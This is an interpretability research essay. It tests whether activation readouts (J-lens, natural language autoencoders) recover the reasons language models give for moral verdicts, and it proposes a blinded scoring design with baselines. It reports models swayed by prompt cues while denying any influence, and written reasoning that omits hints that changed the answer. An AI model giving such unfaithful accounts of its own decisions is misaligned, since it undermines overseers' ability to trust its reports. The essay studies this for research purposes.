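One of the Reddit posts comes from a man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. She asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure, and she felt judged. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, and three models switched to blaming him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now called him paternalistic, and DeepSeek V3 wrote that he should have respected her autonomy.

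Her autonomy is a good consideration and may have contributed to the verdict. But it was equally at stake in the original post, so it can't explain why the verdict changed. The change came from the man's tone, which the models may have treated as evidence about his attitude. A readout that returned "autonomy" would match the stated reasons but omit the effect of his tone.

Across the whole collection, trivial edits such as a remark about the weather changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than chance variation. Adding sentences meant to influence the model, such as a claim that friends had taken the writer's side, changed 10.8%. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

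Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that explanations are rationalisations that depend on the verdict. This goes beyond their evidence, which is mainly counts of words that express confidence ("clearly") or hesitation ("perhaps"). Retelling a story in the third person raised the balance of confident over hesitant words by 0.082 per 100 words, or less than one word in a thousand. Such counts don't show whether the considerations in the explanation changed. Even if they did change along with the verdict, the explanation could be either an honest report or a rationalisation, because a model that reached a new verdict for new reasons should explain it differently.

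Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, made more controlled changes to the prompt and asked the models about them. They asked five models, with and without extended reasoning, which of two groups of people to save. They repeated each question with a cue favouring one group and again with a matching cue favouring the other. Most cues were a single sentence, for example that the user would personally prefer to save young people. On average, a cue moved the choice rate by 15 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points between two runs of the same prompt. The shifts were 17.7 points on questions about social stereotypes and 12.3 points on everyday conflicts between values.

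In the life-saving task, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects were the opposite of what the cue was meant to produce. In some of these cases, the model stated a clear motive in its written reasoning. For example, after a cue in favour of Americans, a model might save nine Nigerians over ten Americans and give avoiding national bias as the reason.

For a sample of trials, Blandfort and colleagues then asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence it and, if so, whether it had succeeded. In 78% of trials from the significant backfires, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. The researchers conclude that the model can recognise the attempt to influence it but not its own reaction.

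Many of the denials behind the 78% figure could be true, because a cue can change the overall rate without changing most individual choices. Without a cue, GPT-5.2 saved the young over the old in 57.2% of trials. When the user expressed a preference for saving the old, it saved the young in 69.9%. If the cue only ever pushed choices towards the young, the model would have made about 82% of its choices to save the young (57.2 out of 69.9) without the cue, and a denial would be correct for each of these. In this example, all the denials could be true even at a denial rate of 78%. It would be surprising if models were that accurate about themselves, but the experiment doesn't show which denials are false.

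The pattern also varied between models. GPT-5.2 accounted for most of the denials, while in 92% of its few backfires on the life-saving task, DeepSeek V3.2 said that the cue had affected it. Stated reasons may therefore be a better standard for checking readouts from some models than from others.

Blandfort and colleagues also had a judge model code the reasoning for 17 possible rationales, including saving more lives, equal moral worth and avoiding discrimination. The judge marked each one as absent, mentioned but not acted on, or mentioned and acted on. The researchers told the judge to use "acted on" whenever the model claimed to base its decision on the rationale, even if the choice contradicted it, so the label doesn't show that the rationale was the operative reason. In a sample of uncued cases where a model saved a clearly smaller group, the model gave saving more lives as its main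 reason 38 times (11.4%). DeepSeek produced 36 of these, apparently because it had mixed up the options.

This coding is useful as a finer description of stated reasons. When DeepSeek reasoned about everyday conflicts, duties and rules came up in about half of the replies but were the main reason in only about 14% of the replies without a cue. Scoring a readout against everything the model mentions is therefore a very different standard from scoring it against the main reason.

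The model's written reasoning did give some indication of how much the cue affected its choices. The cue shifted choices more on average when the model wrote that it would follow it, and the median effect was zero when the model wrote that it rejected it. But the effect was sometimes still large when the reasoning didn't mention the cue. A readout could add something in those cases if it picked up a consideration that affected the verdict but that the model didn't write down.

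### Moral language that hardly varies

Another worry is that models give much the same reasons whatever the question. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz case, which is nearly the same as the medicine question. They collected more than 600 replies and had language models assign each to a stage in Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Stage 4 justifications appeal to law and social order, while those at Stages 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights.

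Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the replies, compared with the researchers' estimate of roughly 20% for people. Only 10% of the replies were at Stage 4, where about half of human answers fall. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally produces such reasoning.

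The finding about language is convincing, at least for these dilemmas, but the inference from language to reasoning is weaker. It assumes that if models had real moral reasoning, larger models would reach later stages, as people do when they grow up. But a model trained on text written by adults might skip the earlier stages. Replies at the same stage can also give different reasons. For example, one Stage 5 reply can be about a child's right to life and another about a patient's right to the truth.

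The study's most direct evidence of a gap between models' stated reasons and their choices is what the researchers call "moral decoupling". Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications for actions that the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. This comparison assumes that actions have stages, but Kohlberg's stages classify the justifications for actions. Someone may refuse to steal out of respect for the law or out of a universal principle about property, so the refusal alone doesn't reveal the stage of their reasoning.

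Kasat and colleagues concede that they have no causal proof and that no humans checked the judges' labels. They also acknowledge a possible circularity, because the language of the highest stages is close to what training rewards. As a partial control, they offer a model trained for programming, which they say uses less moral vocabulary and scores at a lower stage. But by their own figures, that model averaged 5.33, higher than GPT-4o at 5.22 and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B at 5.00.

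Scoring is still a problem if nearly every explanation mentions rights, dignity and harm, because a readout with those words will match nearly all of them, including explanations of other dilemmas. A match on a detail specific to the case, such as the price of the medicine or the thief being a parent, is much better evidence that the readout reflects that particular reply.

### Expert lists of considerations

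Researchers could compare the readout with a list of criteria written by moral philosophers instead of with the model's own explanations. The largest collection of such lists is MoReBench, which has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria. In some scenarios a person wants advice, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others an AI system has to decide for itself how to act. One of these resembles the medicine case, with a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

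Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts, most of them with doctorates. For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the list. A language model then judges which criteria a piece of reasoning meets, and the weighted results make up the score. Only 38.6% of the criteria, about nine per scenario, concern identifying the relevant considerations. The rest cover matters such as clear argument, useful advice and avoiding harm, so a researcher assessing a readout could use only part of each list.

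The scenarios have more than one defensible answer, so the lists must not favour a verdict. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words for each of 30 scenarios, with one group arguing for one conclusion and another for the opposite. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a statistically significant difference. Experts also wrote deliberately weaker reasoning, which scored differently from the good examples, so scores on the lists do vary with quality.

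These scores are surprisingly low for good work by experts, given that a perfect answer would get 1. The most likely explanation is that someone writing a list tries to include every consideration that could matter, whereas someone writing 500 words in support of a conclusion chooses among those considerations. A low score therefore may not mean that a model is unaware of the considerations it omits. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the moral reasoning of the leading models of 2025 was lacking. The philosopher Seth Lazar is more favourable, arguing in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that current models are much closer to at least some aspects of moral competence than most people believe. A fairer test of what a model knows would be to have it write its own list for the same scenario and compare the two lists. A model that knows every consideration could do well on that test and still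 leave half of them out of an ordinary reply.

Longer texts have more chances to meet a criterion, so Chiu and colleagues also report a score that corrects for length. The same problem would affect readouts, because several hundred words from an NLA would have an advantage over twenty words from a lens, whatever the activation encoded.

Even with a fair format, an expert list would be the wrong standard for this model's reasons. Lazar defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. Recognising and understanding reasons is the analytical part, and being disposed to act on them is the practical part. Someone can know the reasons against a theft and still steal. A comparison with an expert list tests moral coverage, which belongs to the analytical part. The experts wrote their lists from the scenarios, without seeing any model's activations, so the lists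 carefully set out the considerations in the prompt.

The experts who argued for the theft earned nearly the same score as those who argued against it, as they should on a test of coverage. But different considerations must have carried the most weight with each group, so the score can't identify which considerations produced a verdict.

An expert list also contains only considerations that ought to matter, while a model's operative reasons may include some that ought not to. A philosopher would be unlikely to list the user's personal preference among the criteria for who should live, yet in the audit by Blandfort and colleagues a sentence about that preference often shifted the choice. If the model's answer to the medicine question depended on such a sentence, an accurate readout would include it but get no credit for it. A readout that listed sensible considerations would score higher,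 even if none of them had affected the verdict.

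## Comparing two readouts with the stated reasons

In a dual-lens comparison, researchers compare each of two readouts of the same activation with the model's stated reasons. The model's own explanation is a flawed standard because it may not describe what produced the verdict, but unlike an expert list, it is at least about this model's reasons. No published study appears to have made this comparison for ethical judgements, so the design is a proposal that combines methods researchers have used for other purposes.

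The J-lens and the NLA make a sensible pair because they have different weaknesses. The J-lens can't express whole phrases. The NLA can, but its text may contain fabricated details.

The nearest precedent for scoring two readouts side by side is about test awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a J-lens and an activation oracle to predict, from the model's activations at the start of its turn, whether it would emit a particular marker. On WildChat, one of the study's benchmarks, the J-lens reached an AUC of 0.821 and the oracle 0.562. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the marker scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

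The J-lens figure depended heavily on how the study turned a ranked list into a score. An extended set of words gave 0.821, while the version labelled as Anthropic's gave 0.676. On another benchmark, even the extended set did no better than chance. Scoring readouts against stated reasons leaves more room for such choices than checking whether a marker is present, because somebody has to decide whether "child" counts as "the child's life".

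### Choosing the cases and the activation

The most useful cases are those where the model's reasons are hard to guess from the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, suggest building datasets from inputs to which the model under study and the model reading its activations respond differently. For moral cases, a researcher could have another model list the considerations it finds in each prompt, then keep the prompts for which the model under study also states a consideration not on the list. The researcher should choose cases using one set of replies and score the readouts against a fresh set. Otherwise, they would be selecting for odd reasons that the model happened to mention once.

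It is also better to leave the word "morally" out of the prompts, because Liga and colleagues found that including it makes moral words dominate the J-lens for nearly every sentence.

Another problem is that verdicts can change from run to run. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgements, uses a simple filter for this. The model judges each scenario eight times with some randomness and once by always taking the most probable token. If the majority verdict from the eight runs differs from the single verdict, the researchers exclude the scenario and count the exclusion.

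The model should give its verdict in one word before explaining it, so that the activation at the last position of the prompt leads directly to the verdict. Both readouts should use that activation. *Principled Under Pressure* similarly requires a single-letter reply when it asks a model to act in a scenario, so the model's first token is its decision.

An activation taken after the explanation could contain the reasons that the model has just written. Li and colleagues trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15, then had an ordinary language model answer factual questions from the rebuilt text. With the activations from all positions, this worked about as well on most of their tasks as an activation oracle that read the activations directly. On naming a country's currency, for example, accuracy was 0.82 with the rebuilt text and 0.79 with the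 oracle. Rebuilding the text from a single activation was less accurate, but a few recent reasons are much easier to recover than a whole passage. We would therefore expect copying alone to produce a match at the end of the explanation, whether or not the reasons influenced the verdict. At the end of the prompt, a readout can copy only the prompt, and a baseline can measure how much that contributes.

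Both readouts should also use the same layer, or they might differ only because their layers do. An NLA normally reads the layer it learned to describe, so the J-lens should read that layer too. But one layer may not be enough. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which used models trained on the secret-word game, an NLA trained on layer 24 found six of the words, including "snow" and "flag", more reliably when it received an activation from an earlier layer. Another NLA, which took layers 8 to 35 together and rebuilt only layer 24, was more sensitive to the early layers. A researcher could repeat the comparison with such an NLA and a J-lens over the same layers, but a single shared activation makes the main result easier to interpret.

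### From readouts to scores

Neither readout returns a list of considerations. Many of the words from the J-lens will be about grammar or the expected answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reproduces the standard prompt for an NLA's verbalizer, which calls for two or three snippets describing a vector's content. A reasonable response to this prompt might be that the text is a question about ethics and that a yes or no will follow. Someone therefore has to extract the considerations, and for more than a handful of cases that will mean using another language model.

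The extracting model should not see the prompt or the model's reply. If it knew the case, it could easily turn the words "child", "shop" and "steal" into the claim that a child's life outweighs a shop's property, even though the J-lens never returned that claim. It should also write its results for both readouts as short phrases in the same style, because otherwise the judge could immediately tell which readout they came from.

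The judge is a person or model that compares these phrases with the stated reasons. The judge should not know which readout a phrase came from, or whether it came from a readout at all, since some lists will be baselines. Zhao and colleagues provide a partial precedent for this blind scoring, because their separate question-answering model sees only the readout's text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) is a precedent for judging each claim separately. It audited 1,517 claims from one NLA's descriptions of web text, although it checked whether the claims were true of the activation rather than whether they matched anything the model had said.

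It is harder to decide how strict the judge should be. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the categories that people and models chose to explain their ethical judgements. One set of items concerned whether an excuse was relevant to a duty. Suppose someone promised to water a neighbour's plants and says they needn't do it because the neighbour has a blue door. An annotator would call the excuse irrelevant, while a model might say that neglecting the plants is wrong. The human annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, in 37.9% of cases, but the leading commercial models chose "morally wrong" in 57.0% and the open models in 55.8%. Both answers criticise the person who broke the promise, but for different reasons.

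A judge that matches only topics would miss this difference. A better judge would record both whether the readout mentions the same consideration as the stated reason and whether it gives that consideration the same role, such as counting against the theft. A J-lens list can only meet the first criterion, so comparisons between the two readouts have to use that one. The second is still informative for the NLA.

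Each readout then gets two scores:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{stated reasons with a match}}{\text{all stated reasons}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{readout considerations with a match}}{\text{all readout considerations}}$$

Recall measures how much of the explanation the readout covers, and precision measures how much of the readout appears in the explanation. Each phrase in the readout should match at most one reason, because otherwise a vague word such as "harm" could match most of the explanation.

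Recall and precision are both needed because a longer readout can raise recall just by having more chances to match. A verbalizer can also write several different descriptions of the same activation. Pooling them would raise recall without making any of them better, so it is safer to score each description and average the results. Precision counts every unstated consideration as an error. Some of these will be inventions, but others may be considerations that the activation encoded and the model left out of its reply, which a readout would ideally find. A low precision score is therefore a reason to check the unmatched items, but doesn't by itself show that the readout was wrong.

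### Three baselines

A recall of 60% means little until we know what a list made without the activation would score. The most demanding comparison is the prompt-only baseline, in which another model sees only the prompt and lists as many considerations as the readout does, in the same style.

Li and colleagues tested two ways of reading activations, an activation oracle and Patchscopes, on questions such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's prompt and needs no extra training. They ran the tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral, a model of similar size. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of each model the original text and the question. For Llama, average accuracy was 0.64 with the oracle, 0.38 with Patchscopes and 0.64 with the baseline. For Ministral, the figures were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. Neither method beat the baseline on average, so good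 performance on these questions is not evidence that a method reads anything beyond the input.

In a second experiment, the reading model's own knowledge got into its answers. Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and trained the model under study on their biographies. A reading model that had not been trained on these people named the right country in 72% of cases when the attributes fitted the stereotypes attached to the names, but in only 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes. With made-up names and attributes, it scored zero on every question, even though the model under study had learned the facts. The researchers also taught the facts to the reading model and not to the model under study. A faithful reading model should then have failed, but this one named the favourite food it had been taught in 45% of cases, from at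 most ten possible answers.

The same thing could easily happen in ethics. If an activation encodes little more than a theft and a sick child, a verbalizer could add the special duties of parents from its own general knowledge. An NLA's training makes this more likely, because its early examples are Claude's guesses, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that implausible guesses can survive later training almost intact. A good prompt-only baseline would therefore give the prompt, instead of the activation, to the model the verbalizer started from. Using a stronger model would make the test harder.

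A readout that only matches this baseline could still be accurate, because the model's reasons may be exactly what anyone would expect from the prompt. A control that keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model would help distinguish an accurate readout from a guess based on the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with three copies of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The user's message was identical for all three, and the same verbalizer gave three different answers, which could not have been inferred from that message. For ethics, researchers could train one copy of a model to prioritize property and another to prioritize life, then check whether the readouts of the medicine prompt differ accordingly.

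The wrong-case baseline checks whether the readout depends on this particular activation. The researcher takes the readout of an activation from another moral case and scores it against the stated reasons in the medicine case. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar check, keeping the candidate concepts the same and changing the activation to test whether the ranking depends on it. A readout full of stock words such as "harm" and "rights" would score about equally well whichever activation it came from. The other case should be fairly similar to the medicine case, because outscoring a readout about tax law would be weak evidence. Many of Samway and colleagues' 640 trolley problems differ in only a few details, so using two of those as the cases would make the test much stricter.

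The remaining baseline measures chance matches by the judge. The judge receives considerations drawn at random from other cases, in the same number and style as a readout's, and the researcher counts how many it accepts. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated pairs, and that these errors are independent. With $k$ considerations in the list, the probability that a given stated reason gets at least one false match is

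$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

A list of four would match a given stated reason by accident about 19% of the time, and a list of twenty about 64% of the time. A J-lens list of twenty words could therefore recover most of the stated reasons by accident, unless the extraction step shortens the list or the judge is very strict.

Li and colleagues saw something similar with Patchscopes, which produced a separate output for each layer where they inserted the activation. They counted an answer as correct if any output contained it. On the shuffled biographies, the Patchscopes outputs included the right favourite sport in 24% of cases and the right game in 27%, compared with 8% and 1% for the oracle, which had one attempt. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to lucky guesses among a small number of sports and games. The number of common moral considerations is probably not much larger.

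### The medicine case with invented numbers

The results in this example are invented. Suppose the model says "yes" to the medicine question and then gives five reasons: the child's life is at stake, the shop has a right to its property, a parent has a duty to their child, there is no time to raise the money, and the family can repay the shop later. The judge's matches are as follows.

| Stated reason | J-lens | NLA | Prompt-only list | NLA on another case |
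|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child's life | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| The shop's property | Match | Match | Match | – |
| A parent's duty | – | Match | Match | – |
| No time to raise the money | – | – | – | – |
| Repaying the shop later | – | – | – | – |
| Recall | 2/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |

The J-lens list includes "dying" and "theft", which are enough for two loose matches. It also includes "parent", which the judge reasonably does not count as a duty. Three of the four considerations in the NLA description match, so its precision is 3/4. The unmatched one is that the parent might be arrested.

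The last column is a readout of an activation from a different case, about lying to a dying patient. That readout also mentions a life in danger, so it gets one match. The NLA's recall on the activation from the medicine case is higher, at 3/5, which suggests that its description is specific to that case and not just general moral vocabulary.

But the NLA adds nothing beyond the prompt, because another model produced the same three matches without access to the activation. Being specific to the case is a weak test when the prompt contains a theft and a dying child, since a readout can pass it just by recovering the topic.

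Readouts with the same recall can match different reasons, so the individual matches matter too. If the NLA had found the child's life, the lack of time and the later repayment, its recall would also have been 3/5, but two of those matches would have been reasons that the other model did not anticipate. Recalculating recall for only the stated reasons missing from the prompt-only list captures this difference. The NLA scores 0/2 on these reasons in the table and would have scored 2/2 in the alternative.

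The possible arrest in the example might be something the model considered but did not state, or it might equally be something the verbalizer associates with theft. If the prompt-only list also mentions arrest, as it easily might, there is even less reason to attribute the idea to the model under study.

A single case is too little evidence for a conclusion, because with five stated reasons, one extra match raises recall by 20 percentage points. With a hundred cases of five reasons each, the standard error for a recall near 60% would be about 2 points if every match were independent. The true uncertainty would be larger, because reasons within a case tend to be matched or missed together.

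### What each pattern would mean

The best result this design can produce is that both readouts return a stated reason that the prompt-only list lacks. This makes it less likely that the verbalizer invented the reason, because the J-lens has no verbalizer. But it is weaker evidence than matches from two independent readouts, because both start from the same vector.

Both methods are also built from the model under study. If the activation contains the topic of the prompt, both readouts will tend to return it. Suppose each readout wrongly attributes a reason to the model in 10% of cases. If the errors were independent, both would make the same mistake in at most 1% of cases, but if most of the errors came from the wording of the prompt, the figure could be close to 10%. Agreement between the J-lens and the NLA is therefore much stronger evidence of what the activation encodes than of what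 influenced the verdict.

A reason that only the J-lens returns may be real but missing from the NLA's description, since a good reconstruction doesn't require every word the J-lens picks up. The main alternative is that the match is due to chance, which is more likely with a long word list, so such matches need to occur well above the judge's chance rate.

The opposite result, in which only the NLA succeeds, has more possible explanations. The consideration may have no one-word name, like the family's ability to repay the shop later, in which case the J-lens could hardly return it in a form that a judge would recognise. The activation might also encode the consideration in directions that the J-lens mostly ignores. Or the verbalizer may have invented it. The prompt-only baseline helps detect such inventions, but only those that another model would also come up with. A more unusual invention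 could match a stated reason by chance, though this should not happen often across many cases.

When both readouts miss a stated reason, the model may have made the reason up afterwards, but the miss is poor evidence that it did. The relevant information could be at another layer or position, or in a form that neither method captures. For example, the model might have reached "yes" through several considerations at earlier positions, with only their combined effect arriving at the last one. The stated reason would then have influenced the verdict without being readable in the activation that the researchers chose.

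### A test of what the J-lens leaves out

One researcher has compared the J-lens and the NLA on Llama-3.3-70B, in an informal experiment that was not about ethics. It tested whether an NLA can read the part of a concept's representation that lies outside the J-lens directions. The answer affects how to interpret a consideration that only the NLA returns.

The researcher made a vector for each of 24 concepts, including elephants, fear, justice and secrecy. For each vector, they asked the model to talk about the concept, took the activation at the last token, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. A publicly released NLA for layer 53 named all 24 concepts from these vectors and named no concept from random vectors. In a harder check, the researcher added a concept to the activations of a neutral text, weakly enough that it made up only a minor part of them. The NLA named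 the concept in 46% of cases, and never when the researcher had added nothing.

The researcher then trained a J-lens for the same layer and split each concept vector into a part inside the J-lens's strongest directions and a part outside them. They scaled both parts to the same length and added each separately to the model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an inserted thought. When the split used the 2,000 strongest directions, the model named the concept in 80% of cases with the inside part and never with the outside part. The NLA named the concept every time from either part.

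They also combined the outside part of one concept with the inside part of another, such as loneliness with justice. In 12 trials with six such pairs, the model named a concept three times, always the one from the inside part. The NLA named both concepts in all 12 trials.

The weakest point of the experiment is the choice of 2,000 directions. The researcher first used 200, and a trial with six concepts gave the expected result. With 16 concepts the result reversed, and the model named the concept about half the time from the outside part and never from the inside part. After this reversal, the researcher tried a range of values and chose the one with the clearest separation. There was no obvious cutoff, since the strongest 200 directions covered about 6% of the concept vectors' squared length, 1,076 covered half, and 4,450 covered 90%. The J-space also only approximates the model's working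 space, as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* notes, so material outside a particular split may still be inside the workspace.

The outside part also seems to have stayed connected to the model's words. In neutral text, adding it raised the log-probability of the concept's word by at least 13.7 on average, which multiplies the probability by almost a million (from a tiny starting value). Later layers might have turned the outside part back into J-lens directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* checked for this in the original experiments on Claude by holding the concept's J-lens values fixed in every layer, and the outside part's small effect on the model's choice of word disappeared. The Llama write-up reports no equivalent check.

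Even so, the NLA's success with the outside part is good evidence that it can detect content that a J-lens would rank low or miss, so a consideration that only the NLA returns is not necessarily a confabulation. The J-lens also seems able to detect content that the NLA misses. In a preliminary test on counting the characters in a line, the J-lens showed the exact number, while the NLA gave only vague and partly invented descriptions.

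The perfect scores are unlikely to carry over to moral cases, because they come from single concepts that the researcher inserted. Even then, some descriptions included invented details such as dragons and the Batman franchise. A consideration in an ordinary moral prompt shares its activation with the rest of the case, so the 46% from the neutral text is probably a better guide. Anyone who repeats the experiment with considerations such as a parent's duty should choose the number of directions beforehand, using a separate set of concepts.

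## What a match would establish: the theoretical argument

Suppose a dual-lens comparison goes well in the medicine case. The NLA's description mentions that the family could repay the shop later, the model then gives this as a reason for its "yes", and no other model guessed it from the prompt. People could take this match as support for any of four claims.

| Claim | In the medicine case | What would refute it |
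|---|---|---|
| The readout identifies this activation | The description fits this activation better than activations from similar cases | Using the description, a model picks out the right activation no more often than chance |
| The activation encodes what the readout attributes to it | The activation carries information about later repayment | Across many versions of the case, nothing in the activation depends on whether the family could repay |
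| The encoded content affects the verdict | The representation of repayment pushes the model towards "justified" | Weakening or strengthening that representation leaves the preference for "justified" over "wrong" unchanged |
| The content explains the verdict in the way the stated reasons say | Repayment matters because it makes the shop's loss temporary | Repayment pushes the model towards "wrong", or matters just as much when the shop was about to throw the medicine away |

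The claims get stronger down the table, but a description can be true without identifying a particular activation. For example, "This is a question about ethics" is true of thousands of activations. The dispute over NLAs is mainly about whether a description can identify an activation and still be false.

It is fairly easy to show that a description identifies the activation it came from. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from Chalnev, who developed a method like the NLA independently of Anthropic. Retrieval using the descriptions found the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple classifiers did better at sorting the same activations into categories. Chalnev did not take the retrieval rate as evidence that the descriptions were good.

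### The sufficiency argument

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reconstruction score depends on a description only through the activation that the reconstructor produces from it.
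2. To produce the right activation, the reconstructor needs text that picks it out from others, but not an account of what it does in the model.
3. Text can pick out an activation and still describe its role wrongly.
4. A good score therefore does not show that the description of the role is correct.

The first premise follows from the formula for the error, $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. The description affects the error only through $\hat{h}$, so two descriptions that lead to the same $\hat{h}$ have the same error, even if one is true and the other false.

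For the other premises, Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words are enough to locate the activation, deleting the claim about bad news would not affect the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstruction. Similarly, in the medicine case, "stealing medicine for a dying child" might locate the activation well enough that a false account of the verdict would barely lower the score.

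Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If Texas had played no part, the answer should have stayed the same, so the experiment could have refuted the explanation that the model used Texas to reach Austin. A reconstruction score doesn't test an explanation in this way. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, and in an idealised case both would produce the same reconstruction, but only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

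There is also some experimental support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from NLA descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but among the false claims, deleting those related to the text's subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld infer that the reconstructor responds to closeness, and that true claims matter more because they tend to be closest. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* likewise describes a reconstruction that depended on wording whose content was false. However, all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the deletions provide little evidence on claims about the model's reasoning.

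The argument is sound, but it is much stronger against some of the four claims than others. If part of the activation represents a decision to soften bad news, a description that mentions the decision should produce a more accurate reconstruction than one that omits it. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can change the reconstruction and raise the score, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to this part of a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to respond mostly to their ordinary meaning. A good score is therefore some evidence, though weak, that the activation encodes what the description attributes to it.

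A match is no evidence that the content affects the verdict. An NLA that reads layer 20 compares two versions of the activation at that layer, so later layers don't affect the score. If someone replaced those later layers with ones that ignored repayment completely, the verdict might change, but every description would keep the same score. The J-lens does take later layers into account, but only as an average over many texts, so it doesn't show whether the content affects this particular verdict either.

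### Written reasoning and introspection

Šekrst and Geld compare NLA descriptions with the reasoning that models write before an answer. When researchers cut this reasoning short or inserted errors, the answer often stayed the same. In other experiments, a hint in the prompt changed the answer, but the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Training can reward a model for a correct answer, or a verbalizer for an accurate reconstruction, even if neither gives a true account of how the model works.

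This part of the comparison holds, although an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the written reasoning went unused. A model may have two ways of reaching the same answer, so it can still get there when one is blocked.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A model reads its own written reasoning before it answers, so that reasoning can help produce the answer. The verbalizer writes its description afterwards from a stored activation, and the original model never sees it. A model explaining itself to a user also has a whole prompt to draw on, and the user may rate the explanation, whereas the verbalizer has only a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this makes the verbalizer less able to add inferences of its own. This is a reasonable hope, but the verbalizer had already learned from Claude's guesses in the warm start what a plausible description looks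 like.

The parallel with human introspection draws on the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 argument that people often lack access to the processes behind their judgments, and explain those judgments using the context and general beliefs about how people decide. In a later experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the faces on some trials. Many participants didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Jonathan Haidt similarly found that when people's reasons for a moral judgment failed one after another, they kept the judgment and looked for more reasons.

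These findings show that a coherent explanation can be wrong, which is all that Šekrst and Geld need, but not that people are usually wrong about themselves. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, which can't establish what any one person has access to. The denials that Blandfort and colleagues collected from language models raise the same difficulty. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon argued that people's reports of information they attended to during a task can be reliable, but that explaining why they decided as they did requires further inference.

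A J-lens list containing "child" and "theft" is somewhat like a report of the information a person is attending to, while NLA output in which repayment makes the theft acceptable is more like an explanation. The analogy is loose because people think aloud while doing a task, whereas the verbalizer interprets a vector afterwards.

Research on introspection applies more directly to the model's stated reasons, and it suggests how those reasons could match a readout when both are wrong. The model might explain its verdict using general beliefs about why people excuse thefts. The verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it could use the same beliefs to fill out its description. The two would then often agree, whatever had produced the verdict. In the experiment with faces, the researchers could tell the explanations were wrong only because they had a separate record of each choice.

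### What Anthropic's reply answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and that the descriptions often make false claims about the text. They recommend reading for themes rather than individual claims, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions. Anthropic adds that claims about internal reasoning are harder to verify than claims about the text. The researchers also support their case studies, several of which come from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, with independent evidence. The evidence includes training data, graphs that trace which internal features contributed to an output, and steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to see how the output changes.

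Their couplet experiment shows how a description can lead to such a test. The description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor $R$. The difference gave them a vector to add to the model's activation:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though this worked only about half the time. But the vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

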